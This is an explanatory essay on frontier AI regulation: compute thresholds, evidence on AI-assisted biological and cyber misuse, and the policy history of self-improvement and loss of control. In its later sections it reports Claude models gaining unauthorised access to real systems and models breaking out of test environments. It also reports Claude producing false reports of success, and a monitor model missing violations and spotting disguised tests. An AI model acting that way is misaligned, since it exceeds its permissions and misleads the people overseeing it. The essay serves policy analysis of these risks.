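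California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more computation than that. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The statute addresses dangers in the duties it creates, and its definition of a frontier model includes no test of danger.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to see what these numbers mean for particular models:

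**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. For every token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. In a 2025 paper, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that amount of data, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

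6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a model with 400 billion parameters needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Threshold | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, biological sequence data | 10²³ | Does not apply to a general model | Does not apply to a general model |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Below, at 63% | Above, at 3.6 times |
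| Executive Order 14110, other models | 10²⁶ | Below, at 6% | Below, at 36% |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Below, at 6% | Below, at 36% |

The larger model would therefore have triggered duties under the European rule but under neither American rule. To reach 10²⁶ operations on the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. Caputo notes that GPT-4 and similar models already fell within the European category, so the European rule applied to products already in use, while the 10²⁶ threshold looks more like an attempt to cover their successors.

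The biological threshold is much easier to reach. A model with 7 billion parameters would cross it after about 2.4 trillion tokens of sequence data. Such a model would not meet the order's own definition, because it has too few parameters and its data are not broad, but the interim rule would still have required a report on it. The officials who drafted the order seem to have been worried enough about specialised biological models to include them even if they did not fit that definition.

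### Why compute became a weaker guide

Compute was attractive because it is easy to measure and known in advance, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn a proxy for the risk it poses. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a definition built on layers of proxies can easily drift from its purpose. Companies may also adapt to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

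The simplest reason for drift is that training has become more efficient. The British discussion paper of October 2023 cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. If that rate continued, a result that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁵, by late 2026. A model with the same abilities would then fall far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. The American export threshold for computers in the 1990s had the opposite problem, covering more and more ordinary machines as chips improved.

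California's legislators faced both problems while drafting SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version the state Senate passed that May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To account for better algorithms, it also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test, so a model had to cross 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This accounted for cheaper chips by excluding large, inexpensive training runs, but it did not cover dangerous models produced by small ones.

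Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold that would fall automatically as algorithms improved. This would account for more efficient algorithms, but not for a change in how companies use their compute. In 2023, the British discussion paper said that developers used the "vast majority" of their compute for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Counting pre-training compute was then almost the same as counting all compute. This became less true as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

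Whether the law applies can depend on which stages of training it counts. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the total would be 1.26 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold, although pre-training alone was well below it. The 400-billion-parameter model would need nearly 1.8 times its pre-training compute in reinforcement learning to reach 10²⁶.

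A model's capability also depends on how it is used, which training compute doesn't measure. A "reasoning" model can work through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time, so the same model can be more or less capable depending on how much computation someone pays for when using it. Customers and outside developers can add to a model's abilities after release by giving it tools or better instructions. The British paper noted in 2023 that such improvements cost very little compared with pre-training, so a wide range of people could make them.

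Caputo's paper, written in early 2025, argues that these changes could undermine nearly every law on frontier AI. It cites reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, but acknowledges that others disagreed. The argument holds even if bigger runs still improve models, because a threshold based on pre-training will miss some capable models if a substantial part of their ability comes from elsewhere. Caputo also expected more companies to reach the frontier by these other routes, which would complicate the work of regulators who had in practice relied on knowing which few companies to watch.

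### How later laws responded

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which addresses the change in training fairly directly. It does not count computation used to run the model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the statute's definitions each year, though changing them would still take another law.

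The AI Act already referred to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Caputo thought that this phrase would need stretching "quite far" to cover reasoning models. That seems right for compute used when a model is run, but reinforcement learning is training in any ordinary sense of the word. The Commission can also designate models by their capabilities, including models that fall below the compute threshold. But it would have to find such a model first, and Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office has the resources to evaluate every candidate. The threshold may therefore matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

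The American federal government went further and dropped compute as the criterion. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and on 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order does not define the term. The order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmarking process for determining which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The government then asks developers to volunteer those models for up to 30 days of examination before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive access.

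This order again defines the models it covers by danger, but it names one danger where Biden's order named three. Testing what a model can do avoids most of the problems with using compute, since it doesn't matter how the model gained its abilities. Keeping the test secret probably also makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below the line. But the government can only test a model that someone has already built. The order therefore puts its check shortly before release, much as the White House did in 2016, and a developer can train a covered model and use it internally before the question of a review arises.

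## Misuse in biology and cyber as the main route to harm

In Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device, nobody intends the harm. The official texts of 2023 more often begin with a person who intends harm, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens or a criminal who uses one to break into a hospital's computers. In these cases the AI system does what its user asks, so the docility that Good thought would make an ultraintelligent machine safe would instead make it more useful to an attacker.

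### What a human culprit gives a government

Governments already employ police and intelligence officers to find people who might use biological weapons or break into computers, and they already have laws against both. Most states renounced biological weapons in a treaty of the 1970s, and Britain made unauthorised access to computers a crime in 1990. Officials who present AI risk as misuse therefore only have to persuade a parliament that familiar kinds of attack may have become easier, rather than that a new kind of danger exists.

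There is also usually an agency ready to work on misuse in biology and cyber, whereas no laboratory with the standing of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, had ever been responsible for superintelligence. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Los Alamos researchers began in the summer of 2024 to assess how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with tasks in biological research.

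Misuse is also easier to measure than the danger from a superintelligence, because researchers can give one group of people an AI model, give another group only the internet, and compare the results. What matters to a government is the difference that the model makes:

**extra expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success**

A model that only repeats what any library holds adds little, even if its answers look alarming. Experiments can estimate only the middle term, and usually for only part of the work. The other two terms are matters of judgement, so people who accept the same experimental result can still disagree widely about the risk. Past attacks are a poor guide to those two terms. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, found only 36 attacks with biological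 weapons among the 209,706 attacks in a database covering 50 years of terrorism. Those 36 killed about nine people in all, an average of 0.25 each. People who worry about AI and biology are concerned about a rare attack that would be very different from these.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies had made promises about the safety of their AI. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The White House announced a second group on 12 September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

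The promises themselves are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where its eight commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every product already on the market was therefore outside their scope. The companies promised to test new models by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

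- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lowering the barriers to developing or acquiring a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find and exploit a software vulnerability
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The first two entries in the commitments assume that a person would use the system to do harm. Barriers to entry matter only if someone wants to get past them, and the weapons in question are ones that governments already fear. The commitments treat cyber capabilities more leniently than weapons because cyber skills are also useful to defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The text does not mention superintelligence or extinction, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the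 statement on extinction two months earlier.

Another commitment, to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees, is also aimed at human adversaries. None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in testing. Companies agreed to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as they responsibly could, so outsiders might learn least about the most serious risks.

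Some analysts already wanted to go further on security grounds. Three days after the announcement, CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, published comments in which Tim Fist suggested that there should probably be limits on how widely a developer could distribute a model that could threaten national security.

### How biology reached governments

Within a few weeks that summer, a small number of people made the case for putting biology near the top of the list. In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and offered information about how someone might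 obtain them. One group met no refusals. The researchers concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified such agents.

The exercise cannot support such a broad conclusion. Every group used a chatbot, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. The students could also use search engines, and they had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics beforehand. Nobody attempted laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise", conceded that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and reported that the chatbots had overlooked an important obstacle in one case.

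In the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) called it an open question whether chatbots taught such subjects better than search engines did. But it also gave reasons to expect that they would. A chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention something the user did not know to ask about.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its own model with biosecurity experts, who used it without the monitoring on its public version. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most areas. Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone. It described the effect as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast"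 and expected real danger within two or three years. Outsiders could not check the findings because the company kept the details secret as too sensitive, and it still wanted to run a comparison with a search engine. It also noted that the subject had a political advantage, since governments are "naturally familiar with" national security.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented these findings to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) grouped the risks by how soon they might arise. Bias, misinformation and copyright disputes were already present or imminent. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science for people to use it for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. The longer-term risks came from systems that people could not control, and included the possibility of existential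 risk. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks. He said current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that their successors would fill in all of these steps unless developers added safeguards.

Amodei called the long-term risks "at least potentially real", but thought their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach through policy. He suggested dealing first with "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". This argument is reasonable as far as institutions go, because a government that tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology has to hire experts, secure access to unreleased models and decide what to do about a bad result, and it would need to do the same to test whether a system could escape control. Amodei proposed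 that the same testing regime should eventually cover both kinds of risk.

The argument is weaker for safeguards. The usual defences against a malicious user are training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its output. Refusal training works only if the model complies with its training, and a system that resists its makers might not.

The senators responded to the biological risks. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported concern in both parties. Its headline linked biological weapons to human extinction, although Amodei had placed the two risks in separate time periods.

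### The British discussion paper

The paper that the British government prepared for the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), came out on 25 October. Its outside reviewers ranged from Bengio, who was worried about catastrophe, to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. The UK government stated on the publication page that the paper did not represent its policy. The paper sorts risks into three groups:

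| Group | Examples | Source of the harm | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | Unreliable information, disrupted jobs, bias | Ordinary use of AI, often without bad intent | Some harms already visible |
| Misuse | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation | A person who intends harm | Lower barriers for unskilled attackers "almost certainly"; size of the biological risk disputed |
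| Loss of control | People handing over important decisions; AI systems acting to gain influence | Growing dependence on AI, or the AI system itself | Likelihood "controversial" |

Misuse gets about three pages, the same as each of the other groups. In the introduction, the "overarching risk" is a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits. But among the gravest dangers, the government described misuse in firmer terms than loss of control. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

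The misuse chapter covers science, cyber and disinformation. According to the chapter, the models of 2023 had some ability to tailor explanations of laboratory work to a particular user and to design and troubleshoot experiments. It adds that a general model could make specialised biological design tools easier to use, and that developers often release those tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult. The government judged the effect of existing systems on biological and chemical security to be "still limited" and expected it to grow, though significant barriers to new laboratory work remained.

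The endnotes show that the government had little evidence for this. Six of the sixteen notes to the science part cite the same forthcoming report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. The classroom exercise at MIT is the only source for the statement that "studies have shown" that AI may provide instruction on acquiring dangerous materials. A few paragraphs later, the government acknowledged that nobody knew whether frontier models added anything to a web search, because studies did "not yet control for this".

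In October 2023, the public case for concern about biology consisted of an uncontrolled exercise, a company's confidential tests, an unpublished report and an extrapolation. This evidence did not show that chatbots had made biological weapons easier to build, but it was enough to justify testing, since tests are cheap and a deliberate pandemic could kill millions. Testing was mostly what the White House had asked for.

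On disinformation, the chapter warns of cheaper campaigns and messages written for individual targets. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3, an older model, people could pick out its news articles only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### What controlled studies of biology found

The comparison that the British paper lacked was already under way at RAND. Mouton and colleagues recruited 12 main teams of three researchers to play attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others also had one of two chatbots available in the summer of 2023. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9, and RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

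**viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)**

This formula penalises a plan with one serious weakness. A team that scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology got a viability of 2.37, where a simple average would have given 2.88.

Teams with chatbots scored 3.30 on average, and teams without them scored 3.52. The 0.22-point difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), as chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team produced a workable plan. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams all had chatbots. The one whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards earned the highest score, 5.24, but they got their biology mainly from academic papers. The other two, whose members had little experience of either biology or chatbots, finished last and third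 from last.

With so few teams, RAND's study could easily have missed a real effect. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to RAND's public conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The teams had only written plans, and much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon is in the laboratory work.

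By 2025 some results pointed the other way. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small controlled study in which novices using the company's latest model did somewhat better than people without a model, though even the best of the novices' plans contained mistakes that would have made it fail. RAND itself published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded from a series of examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The two RAND publications do not flatly contradict each other, because the later one considers newer models. They also use different kinds of evidence. Examples of useful answers show what a model can do, but measuring how much it helps users requires a comparison with people working without it.

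*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public comparison of novices working with and without AI in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

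Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The detailed results were somewhat better for AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference (p = 0.759) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (p = 0.059) |
| Share of participants completing each of 22 monitored steps | Higher at 21 steps | Higher at 1 step | AI helped people get further, if not to the end |

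Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the course of the study, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

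This study was much bigger than RAND's but had a similar weakness. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The companies' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

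The trial took place at the start of the period in which Amodei had forecast danger, July 2025 to July 2026. In the trial, models with their filters off did not fill in all the missing pieces for beginners. The result is much weaker evidence about people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or about the considerably stronger models of late 2026.

The evidence for emphasising biology is better than in 2023, but it supports a smaller claim than some early warnings made. AI probably gives beginners modest help, and that help is probably growing. The strongest reason for the emphasis is still how bad a successful attack could be. Anthropic has noted that every leading laboratory's safety framework mentions biological risk, and that this is not an obvious choice for general-purpose systems. It said it chose biology because of the potential consequences.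 This is the same reasoning as the Asilomar principle on expected impact, applied to a pathogen instead of a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute has itself taken up biological risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports on a roundtable that the Federation and the Institute held in June 2025.

### Cyber, from forecast to incident

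The British government made more definite forecasts about cyber attacks in 2023. It thought models gave unskilled attackers limited help, because the models often invented things or gave useless answers. Skilled attackers were already using AI to save time, and criminals were using it to imitate voices and write convincing fraudulent messages. The government expected attacks to become faster and more numerous as AI replaced human effort, and thought future systems might carry out attacks on their own. Defenders would benefit too, but perhaps later, and it was unclear which side would gain more.

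Some of the evidence on cyber misuse came from security companies, which have products to sell, and from boasts on hackers' forums, but it concerned things that people had already done or demonstrated. It was also easier to improve than the evidence on biology, because researchers can build a network of computers, let a model attack it and see whether it gets in, whereas nobody can ethically fully test a biological weapon.

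Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models without special cybersecurity training could succeed at multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers if they had a new set of software tools. A model tested without those tools would have looked safer than it was. The British paper had predicted this problem, warning that cheap additions could make a finished model more capable.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which it believed a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions. Claude's output also included false reports of success, much as the British government would have expected. Unlike the untrained people in the 2023 texts, who needed AI to make up for skills they lacked, these attackers were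 probably already capable of such attacks, and AI let them carry out more with less labour.

By 2026, the emphasis on cyber was better supported than the emphasis on biology because it no longer depended on extrapolation. Trump's order of June 2026 moved American policy in the same direction by singling out cyber capabilities. The balance between attack and defence, which the British government had called uncertain, matters more than any single demonstration but is harder to measure.

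On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It discussed them in a notice about improving alignment and security, and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's wording attributes the access to the models rather than to a malicious customer. The British paper had allowed for such a case. It listed cyber offence twice, as something people might do with AI and as a way for an AI system to obtain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.

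## Self-improvement and loss of control, 2016 to 2026

American policy addressed dangers that come from AI systems themselves well before 2023. In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council published a *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* alongside the report that spent one page on superintelligence and proposed no policy on it. The plan was written for the federal agencies that fund research, and in its safety chapter it calls for them to prepare for "recursive self-improvement".

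### Three American research plans

The council defined the term loosely. Software would make substantial changes to itself, doing what human programmers had done before, and the result did not have to be superintelligent. To keep such systems safe, the council asked for four lines of research:

- Self-monitoring: designs in which a system checks that its behaviour still matches what its designers originally wanted.
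- Confinement: ways to keep a system contained while people are still evaluating it.
- Value learning: methods by which a system infers what its users value or intend.
- Stable values: ways of representing a system's values that provably survive self-modification.

The last of these matters most for a system that changes itself, because tests of the first version prove little about the tenth if the system's goals can change. Confinement is useful for any capable system, and it has since become a practical problem. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) mentions announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of testing environments.

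The plan therefore names a system and hints that harm could arise if software departs from its designers' goals. It does not specify how severe that harm could be, places no duty on developers, and leaves each agency to decide what to fund.

Donald Trump's administration updated the plan in June 2019. It kept the 2016 text, including the passage on self-improvement, and put its additions in boxes. The older term thus remained after a change of party, though keeping a passage shows less conviction than writing a new one. The new safety material covered attacks on machine learning, such as doctored images that cause a system to misclassify them.

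Joe Biden's administration issued a third version in May 2023, which describes more severe risks. The long-term risks it lists include the "existential risk" of developing AGI "through self-modifying AI or other means". In that sentence, the risk comes from AGI, and self-modification is only one way of developing it.

Two months later, the White House left these terms out of its agreement with seven AI companies. It used both vocabularies during this period, probably because one document was for research agencies, which can fund work on a possibility, and the other was for companies, which have to know what to test for.

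### From improving to copying

Asilomar principle 22 treated self-improvement and self-replication together. In their 2023 texts, governments mostly kept the references to self-replication and dropped or weakened the references to self-improvement.

| Text | On copying | On improving | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22, January 2017 | Recursive self-replication | Recursive self-improvement | Private statement |
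| White House commitments, July 2023 | Models making copies of themselves | Nothing | Voluntary promise to test |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Models making copies of themselves | "training other models" | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | Models making copies of themselves | "training other models" | Explains a binding law but creates no duty itself |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Self-replication | Self-improvement | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |

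The G7's Hiroshima Process code is a set of recommendations from seven large advanced economies to developers of advanced AI. Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, uses almost the same words.

"Training other models" is closer to self-improvement than copying is, but it is both too broad and too narrow. Developers routinely use a large model to produce training data for a smaller, cheaper one, which is harmless and makes nothing more capable than before. But a model could greatly speed up AI research without ever training another model, by writing better software for the engineers who do the training.

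Self-copying also differs from self-improvement in what grows. If a model and all its copies each copy themselves once a day, there will be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models after ten days. None will be more capable than the original, and they will stop multiplying when they run out of computers. If a system and each of its successors design a system that is 1.5 times as good by some measure, the tenth successor will be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as good as the original. The copies are dangerous mainly because they are hard to find and switch off. The improved system may be in one known building, but the people there may no longer understand it, and the tests they ran on earlier versions may no longer apply.

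Governments had a good practical reason to focus on self-copying rather than recursive self-improvement. An evaluator can put a model in a sealed network, give it access to its own weights and see whether it makes a working copy of itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could replicate on its own and found it ineffective at doing so. Nobody could have run a comparable test for recursive self-improvement. In 2023 improving a model took months, large numbers of chips and hundreds of engineers, so the ability belonged to a company more than to any model.

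The narrower wording left out the feedback central to Good's argument and the problem of goals changing from one generation to the next. The European Commission's expert group had explained that problem in its 2018 draft but later removed the explanation. A perfect copy has the same goals as the original, so there is no need to discuss the problem in a text about copying.

### Loss of control in the Bletchley papers

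The British discussion paper for the summit has a chapter on two processes that could lead to loss of control. In one, people gradually hand decisions over to AI, which could happen even if no AI sought control. A company or army that lets AI make decisions may act faster than a rival that requires human approval, so each has a reason to delegate a little more. Eventually, people may lack the skill or knowledge to take those decisions back.

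In the other process, an AI system works to increase its own influence. It would need both the tendency and the ability to do this. The tendency could come from a person who deliberately gave the system a harmful goal, or from training that produced a goal nobody intended. The government considered a system's abilities to manipulate people, attack computers, and survive and copy itself outside its developer's control.

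Experts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe of this kind was, and the government did not try to settle the dispute. Many experts thought it very unlikely, and some thought talking about it distracted from present harms. Others regarded permanent loss of control as a real possibility.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the paper's Annex A, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. It sets out five scenarios for 2030. In one, a company releases a system that it presents as AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, AI disappoints. The office used the older vocabulary more freely than the main paper did. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a highly capable future system, if misaligned or poorly controlled, could threaten humanity's existence. It added that many experts thought this unlikely, since a model would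 have to gain control of something like weapons or financial systems and then exploit it unnoticed.

This is a weak claim, since it would be true of many dangers that never arrive. But the annex also lists abilities that would increase the risk. It lists self-improvement separately from self-replication, which it gives as one way to evade shutdown, so officials in London evidently distinguished between the two. The declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley mentions unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but neither self-improvement nor self-replication. European legislators later repeated the quoted phrase in recital 110.

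### The term comes back

By 2026 AI companies were using the older term "recursive self-improvement" about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the trend in the company's development work pointed towards it, that this outcome was not inevitable, and that "We are not there yet". Anthropic's engineers were each shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

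Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in an open letter on 14 September that the race towards more powerful AI brings "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues. This is a looser sense of "existential" than Bostrom's. Türk appears to have used the other old term, recursive self-improvement, as well. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, credits him with urging countries to press companies to limit it until research has made it safe. If so, a senior international official had asked for limits on it more than two months before Burnham spoke.

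National leaders were more cautious. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and cited recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards, but did not mention self-improvement. They asked for compulsory testing before deployment and for work towards an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Loss of control had become central to a joint statement by heads of government, though the vocabulary was still that of 2023.

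On 30 November, Burnham spoke about self-improving AI before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He said that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all", and that AI that could improve itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office published the main points the same day.

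The statement can be analysed in the same way as the Asilomar principles. It specifies a system (AI that builds itself) and a route to harm (improvement that people can neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling), but no trigger. The severity is vague, because "dangerous" could describe many levels of harm and the statement does not mention extinction. Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, to be called the Manchester Compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". None of the four singles out self-improvement, whereas Asilomar Principle 22 called for strict controls on self-improving systems. A company could follow all four guardrails while automating its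 research at any speed.

Burnham's warning uses the older term, but most of the domestic measures in the statement deal with cyberattacks, one of the newer concerns. Burnham announced a review of every department's defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools. He also promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget's extra £500 million covers frontier AI testing as well as cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

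### What the AI Security Institute told Burnham

Burnham based the warning on a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute, signed by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The directors' main judgement, which Burnham read to the committee, was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

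ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog that is openly critical of AI companies, sets out the figures behind these judgements:

| Subject | Figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI work that an OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Nearly six eight-hour days | Half a day at the start of the year |
| Research tasks of several hours that OpenAI's agents finish without human help | Nearly half | None given |
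| Anthropic's research and development led by AI, with people supervising | 26% | Under 1% in February |
| Speed at which models improve, as METR estimates it | About double | The earlier rate |
| Logs flagged by automated monitoring at Anthropic that a person reads | About 50 | About 100,000 flagged |

The figures in the first three rows come from the companies and measure activity. Hours of delegated work are a poor measure of its quality. OpenAI's researchers were directing about twelve times as much delegated work as at the start of the year, but no one has suggested that AI was progressing twelve times as fast.

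*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an outside body with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, though not necessarily all of it. At the low end of the range, AI would have made a modest difference, while at the high end, three years of progress at the old pace would now take one.

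A simple formula helps to relate the 26% to the doubling. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly while people did the rest at the old pace, and each step had to wait for the one before, then

**speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)**

With *f* at 0.26, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over half the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90%. Since the most likely value in METR's estimate is well above 1.35, AI is probably also speeding up the projects that people still lead, for example by writing their code. By the same formula, a company's engineers can produce eight times as much code without anything like eight times the progress, because the other steps in the research limit its overall speed.

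The letter's evidence on oversight is in some ways more worrying than its evidence on speed. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. A rule on self-replication would not cover them, because the company started them and no model copied itself. Yet they provide the extra workforce that a self-replicating researcher would have.

People also cannot easily hand the checking over to another model. When the institute's evaluators had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitor a second model, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the second model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained innocent-sounding explanations. The same model identified 85% of test runs as tests, although the evaluators had tried to disguise them. Its good behaviour in those tests therefore gives less assurance about how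 it would behave elsewhere, but this does not show that it would behave badly.

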